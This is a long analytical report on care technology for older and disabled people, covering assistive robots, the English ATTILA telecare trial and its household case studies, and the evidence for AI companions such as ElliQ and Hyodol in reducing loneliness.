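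Some sensors predict when a person will need the toilet. The Health Ministry's figures on them cover saved trips and staff time, but do not show whether anyone began to use the toilet without help. If the alert goes to a carer, the person still depends on the carer coming. Someone who can walk but notices the need too late might manage alone if the alert went to her own phone or wristband.

### Henry Evans and a robot in his home

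A stroke in the brain stem in 2002 left Henry Evans unable to speak and paralysed in all four limbs, though with full sensation, so a walking suit is of little use to him. He and his wife, Jane, have worked with engineers for many years on robots that he can control himself. He calls robots "the best hope for significant independence" for severely disabled people who cannot expect a medical breakthrough in their lifetimes. Miller and colleagues quote this statement in support of AIREC, the humanoid lifting robot.

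*In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) describes a week in September 2016 when Evans, then 54, used a robot at home as a substitute for his own body. He could turn his head a little, bend his left elbow slightly and move his left thumb. He operated the robot with a head tracker and a single mouse button, for 22.5 hours over 16 sessions.

He spent another week with a mobile robot in August 2023, this time using a wearable interface. According to *Independence in the Home* (2023), the researchers asked for his views before and during the study and used them to improve existing functions and add new ones. Few of the Japanese engineers De Togni interviewed worked this way.

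Evans's argument holds even if the robot is no better than a good human assistant, as long as there are times when no assistant is available or things he would rather do without asking. If he can move the robot when he chooses, he has more control over his day even though his body has not recovered at all. He also gains functional independence in any task he can complete using only the robot.

The two home studies only partly support this. They involved one highly experienced user. His wife, who is also his main carer, had helped design the earlier system. He still depends on other people to maintain the robot and set up the equipment. He compares the robot with a medical cure, but a government deciding how to spend money would also have to compare it with more hours of paid assistance.

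### Hundt's disability argument

Hundt applies the disability movement's principle "Nothing About Us Without Us" to eldercare. Most people in care homes are disabled, so they should take part in decisions about the machines meant for them. Hundt agrees with much of Wright's criticism of robots and compares Hug to a "disability dongle". Liz Jackson coined the term for an ingenious device that appeals to non-disabled people and offers a quick fix instead of structural change.

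But Hundt also objects when carers dismiss a robot that a resident likes, as some at Sakura did with Ito and the seal. The principle therefore counts against robots that engineers design without consulting users, but it also supports a resident's choice of robot, even if staff find her attachment distasteful.

Hundt concludes that researchers should compare robots with alternatives that need no robot, and that there should be strong evidence before anyone deploys robots. A stairlift might have helped a man like Murata more than a walking suit, since it could have let him use the upper floor of his house again without training or a therapist.

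These machines give their users different amounts of control. In HAL's muscle-controlled mode, the wearer starts each movement, and the motors add no muscle-driven force if she doesn't try to move. PMDA notes that the suit cannot lock her joints and is therefore unlikely to hold her in a position against her will. But a therapist sets the level of help and, on a treadmill, the speed. Evans has wider control because he decides where the robot goes and what it should do. AIREC replayed a recorded movement when it lifted the mannequin, so a person in its arms would have had no control.

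### Control for people with dementia

Evans's argument applies to many old people. Someone who is physically frail but thinks clearly could decide when a machine should help her stand up, just as the German woman who had had a stroke decided each day whether staff should lift her into her electric wheelchair. The main obstacles are cost and a lack of reliable equipment. Naonori Kodate, reviewing Bender's book, points out that most individuals and facilities cannot really afford robots like HAL.

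Steering a robot is much harder for a person with dementia, who would have to learn the controls, remember them the next day and notice when something went wrong. The Stockholm trial of HAL accepted only patients who could understand the instructions, and Evans had years of practice. A person with mild dementia might manage a single familiar button, but for someone with severe dementia another person will usually have to operate the machine. It may then do exactly what the carer wants without giving the resident any more say than before.

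Hundt's argument is more convincing here because a person can influence a decision without operating anything. A resident can reach for a robot, turn away from it or refuse to stand up. But somebody has to interpret what she does. Hundt uses undiagnosed autism as an example of why a resident like Ito might need a quiet activity and time alone, but acknowledges that it might not apply to her. The example is a useful response to the carers who worried that the seal was making her dementia worse, though it is still an outsider's guess.

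Carers could test such guesses by offering Ito the seal in the sitting room and in her bedroom, on noisy days and quiet ones, and seeing where she takes it and whether she seeks company afterwards. If she repeatedly chose to be alone with it, they would have reason to let her, even if they would have preferred her to sit at the table with the others.

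## Telecare for people with dementia: the English ATTILA trial

Telecare connects alarms, sensors and reminders in a person's home to a relative or a response centre. Much of it works without the user operating anything, so it seems better suited to people with dementia than a walking suit or a remote-controlled robot. English councils have installed it for years, hoping to help people with dementia stay at home longer. In ATTILA, a randomised trial with 495 people, those given a full package of equipment did not stay at home measurably longer than those given a basic one.

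### Two packages of equipment

The researchers recruited people in 11 council areas between August 2013 and October 2016, according to the trial's full report by Gathercole, Bradley and colleagues (2021), *Assistive technology and telecare to maintain independent living at home*. All had dementia or memory problems that suggested it, and a health or social care professional had judged that technology might help them. Their average age was 81. Participants had to have a relative or friend to act as an unpaid carer, and nearly half lived with their carer.

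The researchers randomly assigned 248 people to the full package of whatever devices local staff considered appropriate after an assessment. These included fall detectors, door sensors, medication dispensers, GPS trackers and gas detectors. The other 247 could have only a pendant alarm, smoke and carbon monoxide detectors not linked to a call centre, and a key safe (a small locked box holding a door key for helpers). Both groups could also use ordinary services such as paid carers and day centres.

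The trial therefore compared more technology with less. It cannot show whether a pendant alarm is better than nothing.

Researchers assessed people at the start and four more times over two years. They then telephoned every six months, for up to three years of follow-up in total, to find out who was still at home.

### Time until a move into care

By the end of the trial, 93 people with the full package and 107 with the basic one had moved permanently into a care home. The median time until a move was 127 weeks with the full package and 128 weeks with the basic one. After two years, an estimated 65.6 percent of the full-package group and 63.4 percent of the basic group were still living outside care. (The report labels these figures as admission rates, but it also counts only 75 moves in each group by then, so they must be the shares still at home.)

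The main result is a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which people still at home moved into care in the full-package group divided by the rate in the other group. A ratio below 1 favours the full package. The unadjusted ratio was 0.76 (95 percent confidence interval 0.58 to 1.01). But by chance, the full-package group was slightly better at everyday activities from the start, and people who needed more help with these moved into care much sooner. After adjustment for this difference, the ratio was 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12).

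Even 0.84 may overstate the benefit of the full package, because that group had also scored nearly two points higher on a 30-point test of cognitive ability, and the main analysis did not adjust for this.

The reasons for the moves support the adjustment. The table shows the reasons most relevant to the equipment, as the researchers classified them. They warn that the classification is approximate, because most moves have several causes.

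| Main reason for moving into care | Full package | Basic package |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | 12 | 4 |
| Wandering | 5 | 13 |
| Falls | 13 | 13 |
| Could no longer manage everyday activities | 14 | 29 |
| Carer's health | 9 | 3 |

Telecare should mainly prevent moves into care that result from safety concerns, wandering and falls. There were 30 such moves in each group. The largest difference in favour of the full package was in moves by people who could no longer manage everyday activities, but few of the devices help anyone to wash or dress. The full-package group had better abilities at the start, which more likely explains the difference.

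Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, suggest that the equipment may have made families more aware of dangers, which could explain why more people with the full package moved because of safety concerns. That is plausible, since a daughter whose phone alerts her whenever the front door opens at night will worry more than one who sleeps through it. But the difference could also be chance, since only 12 people with the full package and four without it moved for this reason, and it was one of many reasons compared.

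### What difference the trial could have detected

The researchers had expected half of the people with a basic package to move into care within two years. They made the trial large enough to detect a fall in this share from 50 to 35 percent, which they equated with an average of 55 more days at home. This fall corresponds to a hazard ratio of ln(0.65)/ln(0.50), or about 0.62. The lower limit of the confidence interval for the adjusted result is 0.63, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

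A smaller benefit is still possible. If the hazard ratio *r* is constant over time and 63.4 percent of people with a basic package are at home after two years, the share with the full package is 0.634 to the power of *r*. That is 68 percent for a ratio of 0.84, and 75 and 60 percent for the two ends of the interval. After two years, the extra equipment might therefore keep as many as 12 more people in every 100 at home, or it might lead to three more going into care.

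Many councils would be glad to keep even five more people in 100 at home, especially for an extra £108 per person. On average, the technology and related services cost £322 per person with the full package and £214 with the basic one. The trial rules out an effect large enough to justify the more enthusiastic claims for telecare, but it was too small to show whether the extra money is well spent.

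### Costs, carers and quality of life

Total health and social care costs over two years averaged £909 less with the full package, but the confidence interval runs from £5,336 less to £3,345 more. Equipment made up so little of the total that it hardly affected the comparison, and a few long hospital stays could have outweighed its cost.

Carers completed a 22-question scale of how far caring strains their health, social life and finances, with scores from 0 to 88. Both groups started at just under 30, which counts as mild to moderate burden. After 24 weeks, the groups did not differ in burden, depression or anxiety. The researchers left later questionnaires out of this analysis because about half of the carers were missing by the end of the second year. The trial would therefore have missed any effect on carers that appeared later, when the dementia was more severe.

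Fall detectors did not reduce falls, which is not surprising because they summon help only after somebody has fallen. Just over a third of people in each group had at least one fall recorded as a serious incident (86 with the full package and 88 with the basic one). Wandering incidents affected 25 people with the full package and 36 with the basic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

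People with dementia rated their own health on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire, and the researchers converted the answers into quality-adjusted life years, where 1 is a year in full health. The most worrying result was that the full-package group had 0.105 fewer of these over two years (95 percent confidence interval 0.007 to 0.204), equivalent to about 38 days in full health. Carers' ratings of the same people showed no difference between the groups.

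The trial does not establish that telecare makes people's lives worse. At the two-year assessment, a quarter of the full-package group and a third of the basic group had not rated themselves. The calculation also did not adjust for each group's starting point, and when Howard and colleagues compared changes since the start of the trial, they found no significant difference. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the extra devices made life better.

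### Equipment that did not match the need

ATTILA's researchers let councils and telecare providers choose and install the telecare, to test the service that people in England would ordinarily get. The value of the trial therefore depends on the quality of the telecare people received.

Forsyth, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of need and practice for assistive technology and telecare*, checked what this service consisted of. They used the councils' own forms to list 14 areas that an assessment should cover, such as memory, mobility, daily activities and the person's values. The assessments covered about half of these areas on average, but more than a fifth covered two at most, typically in a one-line email.

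The number of devices that assessors recommended was only weakly related to the number of needs they identified. The equipment then often did not match the recommendations. The table gives figures for some common devices in the full-package group during the first 24 weeks.

| Device | Recommended | Recommended and installed | Installed without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall detector | 75 | 31 | 22 |
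| Alert when the person moves or leaves | 59 | 25 | 12 |
| Smoke detector linked to a responder | 59 | 39 | 8 |
| Medication reminder or dispenser | 56 | 25 | 8 |
| Device to locate the person | 43 | 20 | 8 |
| Pendant alarm | 44 | 22 | 67 |
| Key safe | 18 | 9 | 80 |
| All devices | 572 | 266 | 438 |

More than half of the recommended devices were missing after 24 weeks, and nobody had recommended 62 percent of the devices that were installed. Some of these differences may have been sensible, since a person's dementia can get worse while she waits for an installer, and her family may decide against a camera or a tracker. But the telecare services fitted 80 key safes that nobody had recommended and left out 44 of 75 recommended fall detectors, so they were not tailoring the equipment much to individuals.

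The full package also overlapped considerably with the basic one. Over two years, people with the full package received an average of 4.2 devices, but 42 percent of these were of kinds the basic group could also have. The packages therefore differed by about two and a half devices per person. Only four of the 888 devices were meant for leisure, although the councils' stated aims included better quality of life.

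Defenders of telecare can fairly reply that ATTILA tested telecare that was poorly delivered. The same devices might work better with careful assessment and prompt installation, and Gathercole and colleagues recommend research on this. But a council deciding whether to expand its service needs evidence about what that service will actually install. A trial in which engineers fitted the right sensors in every home would be less informative for that decision, unless the council could afford to do the same.

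### Nine households

Matthew Lariviere, an anthropologist, visited nine of the households with the full package about once a month for up to six months. He made 60 visits and spent 208 hours with ten people with dementia and their carers. *Placing assistive technology and telecare in everyday practices of people with dementia* (Lariviere, Poland and colleagues, 2021) reports on these visits. All participants' names are pseudonyms.

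Some people rejected the equipment or put it to a different use. Lillian Campbell, who had severe dementia, tore the cable of a bed sensor out from under her mattress. This was about as clear a refusal as a person with severe dementia can give, but it led to closer surveillance. Her son bought security cameras and watched the downstairs rooms, where she lived, from monitors upstairs.

Sam Brown, who had only mild impairment, had a device by the front door that played a recording of his daughter reminding him to lock up. It went off whenever anyone in the family fetched their shoes. He switched off the sound but left the device in place, because seeing it was enough to remind him. An inspector would have found the device unused, though it still helped him.

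Mary and Michael Stewart took no notice of their electronic calendar clock. When their daughter asked the date, Michael read it correctly from a set of wooden calendar blocks across the room, which somebody had to turn every day.

Violet Draper's fall detector depended even more on a relative. When she fell, it did not go off, and she did not press the button because she "did not want to be a bother". Her son Thomas, who visited for up to six hours a day, had her pendant exchanged for a wrist model and began reminding her every day to press it if she fell. A couple of months later she broke her leg. The new detector also failed to register the fall, but she remembered to press the button and help came. A record of installed devices would not have shown that she remembered because of Thomas's daily reminders.

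In other families, the equipment replaced some of the care. Arthur Clyde's son used to visit at least once each weekend to check whether his father had heated up and eaten his meals. After Arthur got a fall detector, his son felt safe enough to telephone and ask him instead. This gave the son more free time at weekends, but the detector only registers falls, and a man with dementia may not remember whether he has eaten.

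Lauren Smith lived in another county and followed her father's movements on a tablet. The app showed that he often got up and walked around, which reassured her, but Lariviere rarely saw him leave his chair. On the fifth visit, the dog jumped on the couch in front of the motion sensor and the app registered activity. Lauren began to wonder how much of the activity she had attributed to her father had come from the dog.

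Cases like these help explain why carers in the trial reported no less strain. Several valued the peace of mind, but they also had to explain the devices repeatedly, interpret alerts and deal with failures. Lariviere and colleagues conclude that the equipment could not enable people to live independently unless carers helped to fit it into their lives. ATTILA excluded people without such a carer, so its results provide little evidence about them.

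The study is also limited because one fieldworker made all the visits and every household had agreed to accept equipment. In his thesis, Lariviere (2018) describes the design as a departure from long, immersive fieldwork. Monthly visits of a few hours cannot show what people did with a device between visits. The nine cases show how telecare can succeed or fail, but not how often it does either.

### Staying at home with less control

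ATTILA's main outcome treats everyone outside a care home as living independently. Three of the nine households show how much this can leave out.

William Anansi lived alone and had a GPS tracker. His daughter Claire hoped it would let him go out when he liked, because she could find him if he got lost. One day he left without telling her. The call centre located him at a nearby market where he often went for Caribbean food. Claire rang his mobile phone for ten minutes and also asked the operator to speak to him through the tracker. When he answered, he told her he had eaten lunch. She told him to come home, and he took the bus.

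He had found the market, eaten and got on the right bus, so he evidently did not need rescuing. Claire could have used the same tracker to see where he was and let him eat his lunch. The device could have given him more or less control over his day, depending on how she used the information. Her call was also understandable, because she could not tell from a point on a map whether he was lost.

Mrs Archer, who had severe dementia, lived in sheltered housing with a device that switched off her cooker automatically. One night her granddaughter, who was staying with her, fell asleep while cooking. She woke to the smell of burning and moved the hot pot to the worktop, which began to melt, and the cupboards above caught fire. If she had left the pot on the cooker, the device might have cut the heat in time. The housing manager decided to remove the cooker, with the agreement of the friend who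 looked after Mrs Archer, and to have care workers bring in her meals.

Mrs Archer had not caused the fire. She kept saying that she wanted to cook her own food, and she wondered whether a care worker would "cook her food right". The trial counted her as a success as long as she stayed in her flat, even though she lost an everyday ability and a good deal of control over her life.

Another woman, Rose, received a fall detector when she became frail. Neighbours used to drive her to chapel every Sunday, until they stopped attending. Rose could not walk there, so she stopped too. Another driver would have done more for her independence than any device on the council's list.

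### The Whole System Demonstrator and newer sensors

Before ATTILA, England had already run a large telecare trial, the Whole System Demonstrator. The Department of Health funded it in 2008 to test telecare for people with social care needs, alongside remote monitoring of chronic illness. It did not specifically recruit people with dementia. According to Lariviere and colleagues, telecare did not reduce hospital use or moves into care homes, and it cost more than usual care. However, the mental side of quality of life declined less over twelve months among people with telecare.

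These results did little to slow the spread of telecare. Gathercole and colleagues point out that the government had given councils a Preventative Technology Grant without making clear what the technology was supposed to prevent. Lariviere and colleagues cite research showing that inaccurate accounts of the Demonstrator's findings were widespread and helped keep telecare in use.

Other trials with people who have dementia were few and small. Howard and colleagues mention a meta-analysis of two short trials, which found no significant delay in moves into care. Research in Practice, an English organisation that produces evidence briefings for social care, later looked for studies of whether such technology helps people with dementia. It found three reviews and one randomised trial, ATTILA.

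ATTILA's equipment dates from the 2010s, and newer technology could correct some of its faults. Software that learns a person's routine from several sensors might distinguish Christopher Smith from his dog, and a better fall detector might have noticed that Violet Draper was on the floor. But staff would still have to take recommended devices from the council's storeroom and install them in people's homes, and Claire would still have to decide whether to let her father finish his lunch. A trial of AI monitoring would therefore have to record what staff installed and who responded to the alerts, as well as how long people stayed at home.

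### Family carers in Japan

Whether telecare helps people with dementia at home matters more in Japan than in most countries. More than four times as many people there use in-home care services as live in care facilities, and the official list of priority technologies includes monitoring at home. But the Health Ministry's sensor trials and the large trial in Kanagawa took place in care homes, where staff are on duty all night. Okayama rented out Paro, the robot seal, to people at home, but AIST reports no results from this.

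The anthropologist Jason Danely spent about a decade studying unpaid carers of older relatives in Japan, and he met almost no care technology. He told Wright that the most he saw was an emergency button for calling an ambulance. Robots and AI never came up in conversation. The carers did have to deal with messy medical equipment, such as feeding tubes and colostomy bags. They talked mostly about touch, physical closeness and sensing what the other person felt. Danely thought many of them would find it hard to imagine how technology could support such a relationship.

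He studied experiences of care and did not count devices, so his observation does not show how many Japanese homes have sensors. But it does point to a practical difference, because most of the older people he writes about lived with the relative who looked after them, some for many years. An alarm that alerts a call centre is most useful when nobody else is in the house. A son who sleeps in the next room will usually hear his mother fall, but he lacks a night's sleep or a week off.

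Danely calls this arrangement exhausting and accepts that technology might ease some of it. A door sensor could let the son sleep without listening for his mother's footsteps, if it rarely gave false alarms. In ATTILA, though, nearly half of the people with dementia also lived with their carer, and on average the extra equipment did not measurably reduce the carers' burden.

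## ElliQ and Hyodol: talking companions for people living alone

ATTILA, the English telecare trial, enrolled only people with dementia who had a relative or friend to look after them. Many older people live alone and have no such person nearby, and some public agencies now give them a device to talk to. New York State's Office for the Aging gives out ElliQ, a tabletop robot, and South Korean local governments give out Hyodol, a soft doll that looks like a young child. Both start conversations, remind users to take their medicine and pass on information about the users. Most users who answered surveys said they felt less lonely, but randomised trials have not yet shown whether conversation with a machine reduces loneliness.

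### How ElliQ and Hyodol work

Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) describe the American device in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*. Some of them work for its maker, Intuition Robotics. ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a touchscreen, and its upper part turns towards the user and lights up when it speaks. A camera and a microphone pick up what is going on in the room. An algorithm chooses when to start a conversation and what to suggest, based on the time of day, the user's earlier responses and the mood of what they say.

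Hyodol acts like a loving grandchild. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes sensors in the robot's head, ears, hands and body that respond to touch, and a microphone and motion sensors that register speech and movement. Users can answer it without speaking. For example, it asks them to hold its hand once they have taken their medicine, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*.

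| | ElliQ | Hyodol |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Lamp-like tabletop device | Doll about 50 centimetres tall |
| Prompts | Conversation, games, relaxation, video calls, health reminders | Medicine, meals, exercise, quizzes, songs |
| Records | Use, conversations, answers to questions about well-being | Touch, movement, speech, and answers about mood, pain, meals, medicine and sleep |
| Reports | A weekly summary that users can share with their doctor | Monitoring data, through an app, to relatives and local welfare centres |

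Both devices can also call for help. Fortune (2023) reports that when Elicati, a New York widow, fell in her TV room, ElliQ responded to her call for help by dialling her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. Because the device cannot move, it would probably have missed a fall at the other end of the house. In Uijeongbu, a city near Seoul, users hold the Hyodol doll's hand for more than three seconds to send an emergency message to a relative or official, according to Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si*. If users also use the same hand to confirm that they have taken their medicine, a long, affectionate squeeze could easily set off a false alarm.

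Language models have mainly changed how these companions converse. Hyodol used to follow fixed rules, and users complained that it could not keep up a natural exchange. In *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*, Lee, Baek and Park (2026) studied a version with ChatGPT-3.5, which could respond to whatever people said. Its users still wanted it to remember earlier conversations and important events in their lives. The models of 2026 are far more capable than ChatGPT-3.5. ElliQ now offers AI-generated painting and a way to record and share life memories.

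New York planned to give out 834 ElliQs and had placed more than 300 by September 2023, according to Fortune. The number of Hyodols is less clear. 구 (2026), in *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통*, reports that 185 local governments had them in June 2026 but puts the total at about 500 dolls, or fewer than three each. Hyodol's maker counts around 14,500 in use, including privately owned dolls, according to the Inquirer (2026). The higher figure is more plausible, since Jung and colleagues had 278 users in a single study.

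Korean officials also hope that such devices will prevent "lonely deaths", in which someone dies alone and nobody finds the body for a long time. The country recorded more than 3,920 of these in 2024, according to The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026).

### The evidence behind the makers' and agencies' claims

The best-known claim for ElliQ is that it reduced loneliness in New York by 95 percent. In WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023), Greg Olsen, who runs the state's Office for the Aging, cited overwhelmingly positive results and called the device cost-effective. The figure comes from 107 people who had had an ElliQ for at least 30 days, which leaves out anyone who returned it sooner. It probably means that 95 percent of these users reported feeling less lonely, not that their average loneliness fell by 95 percent. This is a much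 weaker claim, because even a slight improvement would count.

Broadbent and colleagues give more detail about a survey of ElliQ users in 15 American and Canadian programmes, which 173 of the 278 people approached answered. Eighty percent of respondents agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74 percent rated their quality of life as better or much better, and 56 percent agreed that ElliQ helped them connect with other people. If none of the people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the share who did would be 50 percent of everyone approached. The true share is probably between 50 and 80 percent, because the people who answered had used the device on more days than those who didn't.

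ElliQ itself presented the survey questions, so users who regard the device as a friend may have found it hard to answer that it had not helped. The survey also had no comparison group.

The New York users interacted with ElliQ over 30 times a day, six days a week, for a total of 23 minutes a day, according to LeadingAge, an American association of non-profit providers of services for older people. The interactions were mostly brief, averaging about 46 seconds.

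The study of Hyodol by Jung and colleagues is stronger because it measured people before and after about six months of use. The 278 participants lived in rural parts of Korea with few medical services. Their average age was 81, and 93 percent lived alone. Their average score on a 15-point depression questionnaire fell from 6.69 to 5.05, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness fell from 44.0 to 41.3 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which runs from 20 to 80. Their self-reported score for taking medicine reliably rose slightly, from 11.2 to 12.2 out of 20.

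But this study had no comparison group either, and the doll was only one of several things that could have helped. Participants also received home care services and had video sessions with psychological researchers for assessment and counselling. They answered the first survey between December and March and the second between July and November, when the weather may have lifted their mood. The researchers selected people who already had the doll and wanted remote mental health care, so the study provides little evidence about people who disliked it from the start.

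The fourteen participants clinically diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not measurably improve. The group is small, but the result supports the researchers' view that the doll alone is not enough for people with more serious depression. Scores on the depression questionnaire improved by 4.7 points among participants who started conversations with the doll most often, compared with 1.0 among those who did so least. Talking may have helped them, or people whose mood was improving may have felt more like talking.

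The evidence on staying at home is much weaker. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) links ElliQ to people's wish to grow old at home, and LeadingAge mentions a user named Lucinda who had fewer emergency room visits after seven months. Unlike ATTILA, the studies by Broadbent and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues did not measure how long it took before people moved into care. Reminders might help someone manage alone for longer, but these studies don't show whether they did.

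### Randomised trials of conversational companions

The newest trial data come from Japan. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) studied 73 people aged 65 or older in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. They randomly assigned participants to use BOCCO emo, a small talking robot, for four weeks or to receive it later. Loneliness decreased and psychological well-being improved. However, human operators and relatives talked with the participants through the robot, so the trial tested remote contact with people more than an artificial companion.

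In a follow-up analysis, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) pooled the results of 67 people from both groups. Their loneliness fell by an average of 2.6 points on the UCLA scale while they had the robot, but individual changes ranged from an 18-point drop to a 13-point rise. After adjustment for other differences, people who got the robot immediately improved by about 3.2 points less than those who had waited. If the unadjusted averages differed by as much, loneliness in the immediate group fell by only about one point. The benefit in the original trial would then have come partly from the waiting group becoming lonelier.

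Romi, another Japanese robot, is more like ElliQ because it talks using its own AI, which was trained on Japanese conversations. One Japanese city has used Romi in a project with residents since fiscal 2023, according to *Efficacy of human–robot interaction on local residents* (Kuroishi, Kikuchi and Kazawa, 2025).

Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, combined eight randomised trials with 611 people. In the seven trials that measured depression, people with a device had slightly fewer symptoms on average than those without (*g* = 0.25, 95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.48, on the same scale as *d* in the Paro trial). Some of this effect has little to do with companionship, because the trials included cognitive training on a computer. Programmes focused on mental exercise had more consistent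 effects than those focused on companionship.

Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and their combined result was too imprecise to show whether the devices helped. The estimate favoured the devices (*g* = 0.67), but the confidence interval ran from a benefit of 2.57 to a harm of 1.23. One of the three, an American trial with 50 people, tested a conversational voice system over 12 weeks. Another used a companion robot in weekly group sessions, and the third used a social robot for two weeks.

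Reviews that include studies other than randomised trials are more favourable. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that among older people without dementia, loneliness improved by 0.35 standard deviations and depression by 0.46. These figures compare people before and after using a device, because too few of the studies had usable comparison groups. None of the studies had assessors who were unaware of who had used a device. The improvement in depression is nearly twice as large as in the randomised trials. This could be because some people would have felt better anyway, but the two reviews also cover different studies.

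*Wired for companionship* reports that social robots have a large effect on loneliness, and that the effect is larger in studies with control groups than in those without. This difference favours the robots, but three randomised trials with widely differing results do not support such a confident conclusion.

Satake and colleagues found only one study of a companion based on a language model. They left both that study and the ElliQ survey out of their calculation because neither had the data they needed. The average improvement they report therefore comes entirely from older systems, and newer companions may do better or worse.

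### Grandchild, friend or nuisance

Many users treat Hyodol as a child in their care. They knit clothes and hats for it, tuck it in at night and attach notes such as "Thanks to you!", according to Jung and colleagues. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* describes a man who at first just thought the doll was smart, then began telling it stories about his childhood as if it were his grandson. When a sensor detects someone coming home, the doll says it has been waiting for them, which raises the same question about deception as Paro does.

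Lee and colleagues studied how users' conversations with the doll changed over eight months in 2024. They analysed more than 13,000 pieces of conversation from 12 people: four older adults, four middle-aged men and four people with disabilities. In the first two months, users mostly gave commands, such as telling the doll to sing. Later they greeted it, asked whether it had slept well and gave it affectionate nicknames. Among the older adults, 29 percent of the coded remarks expressed feelings, 13 percent were about meals and 0.2 percent asked for general information. The two older women talked to the doll about five times as much as the two older men.

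The researchers chose these 12 because they used the doll a lot, so their experiences illustrate attachment to it but don't establish how common that attachment is. Some ElliQ users who answered the survey had used it every day since registering, while at least one had used it on only 18 percent of days. ElliQ starts conversations several times a day, which surprised or annoyed some people. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found unprompted talk intrusive or patronising, or felt that it threatened their independence.

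A user has more control over her day if she can set how often the device speaks. The Korean users wanted to adjust both the frequency of prompts and the emotional tone. Without these settings, a user can refuse mainly by ignoring the doll or putting it away, and a welfare centre that sees no activity may then check on her.

Users confided in the doll because they felt it would not judge them. One man asked it to introduce him to a girlfriend. The system recorded every conversation, software transcribed the audio, and a researcher listened to the recordings to correct the transcripts. The participants had agreed to this, but someone who has lived with a doll for months may forget the recording when she complains about her son. ElliQ's terms of service also include consent to share data with partner organisations. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*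 (Zhang and Qin, 2026) finds continuing concern about privacy, trust and user control in research on AI for lonely older people.

### The work behind an alert

Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) describes Hyodol as a first line of defence for care workers who cannot be with every client all day. The doll monitors users' mental state and sends the workers reports on people who may need help, which someone then has to read and follow up with a phone call and perhaps a visit.

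The amount of work this creates depends heavily on the number of false alarms. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* tested whether records of how people use the doll could reveal a risk of depression. The method found most of those at risk but also flagged many who were not. Suppose 18 of 100 users are at high risk, and the software finds 16 of them but also flags half of the other 82. A social worker would have to contact 57 people to reach those 16. That may still be quicker than contacting all 100, but the centre would need time for 57 calls.

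American doctors had a similar problem with ElliQ. They had no time to read detailed daily reports on dozens of patients, so the developers worked with a family practice on a weekly summary. Broadbent and colleagues add that doctors need to be paid for reading it, and that programmes need a telephone helpline and technicians who can visit. In the study by Lee and colleagues, social workers provided technical help and monitoring on top of their usual casework.

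### Do companions replace human visits?

Critics worry that families and governments will use a talking companion as an excuse to visit less. One son in the English telecare study visited less once his father had a fall detector. A talking companion might make this more likely than a fall detector does, because it seems to provide company as well as safety. Lee and colleagues point out that a robot cannot take lasting responsibility for someone, relieve poverty or settle a family quarrel.

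The usual reply is that many users would otherwise have nobody to talk to. In *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, by Ma and Van Trieste, Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old who lives alone south of Seoul, says her doll is better than her daughter because the doll is right beside her and her daughter lives far away. A man in his sixties whom Dawn describes had lived alone since the mid-1990s before he got his Hyodol, and taking away the dolls would not bring him or Bang more visitors.

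Murayama and Takase's results give this reply some support. In the Tokyo trial, people who had less contact with family and friends beforehand tended to improve more, by about 2.1 points for each step on a three-step scale of contact. But the robot connected them with other people, so the finding may show that isolated people benefit from human conversation.

Some evidence also suggests that a companion can fail to help the people who use it most. In the Korean study, the middle-aged men talked to the doll more than anyone else, one of them averaging 20 exchanges a day, but loneliness stayed the same or rose in several of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that closeness to a robot may make people more aware of what they lack. The men may equally have talked more because they were becoming lonelier. With only four of them and no comparison group, the study cannot show which explanation is right.

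The reply is right about people who have no visitors now, but the agency that buys the device partly decides whether they get any. New York's Office for the Aging also runs visiting programmes and telephone networks, and Olsen says in Audacy's *‘Epidemic of loneliness’* that its technology builds on existing services. ElliQ adds company on the days when nobody comes if the agency keeps those services, but the critics are right if it cuts them to pay for more devices. *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026) reports a similar view from the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, who regards AI as a supplement to human company and an imperfect substitute for it.

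Neither the ElliQ survey nor the study by Jung and colleagues counted human visits before and after the device arrived. A better test would randomly give some lonely people a companion and others regular visits or calls that cost the same, and record all their human contact. A companion could increase such contact, since Korean users introduced Hyodol to neighbours and relatives, and ElliQ can place video calls.

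### When the service ends

A companion that depends on its maker can stop working even if nothing in it is broken. Intuition Robotics rents ElliQ out and updates its software every three or four weeks. If the company closed or an agency stopped paying, users could lose the conversation, the reminders and the link to someone who can help, all at once. A Hyodol that uses ChatGPT also relies on OpenAI's servers, and without them it could not use the model to hold a conversation. An old Pepper, by contrast, can still lead exercises.

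Even while the service continues, a familiar companion may start to talk differently or forget what someone has told it if the maker switches to a different language model.

None of these studies followed users through a shutdown, but the one by Lee and colleagues ended similarly, with the researchers collecting the dolls after eight months. Older participants had said things like "I feel lonely without you" to the dolls. The researchers interviewed everyone at the end, but they last measured loneliness in the eighth month, so the scores do not show how people felt after weeks without the doll.

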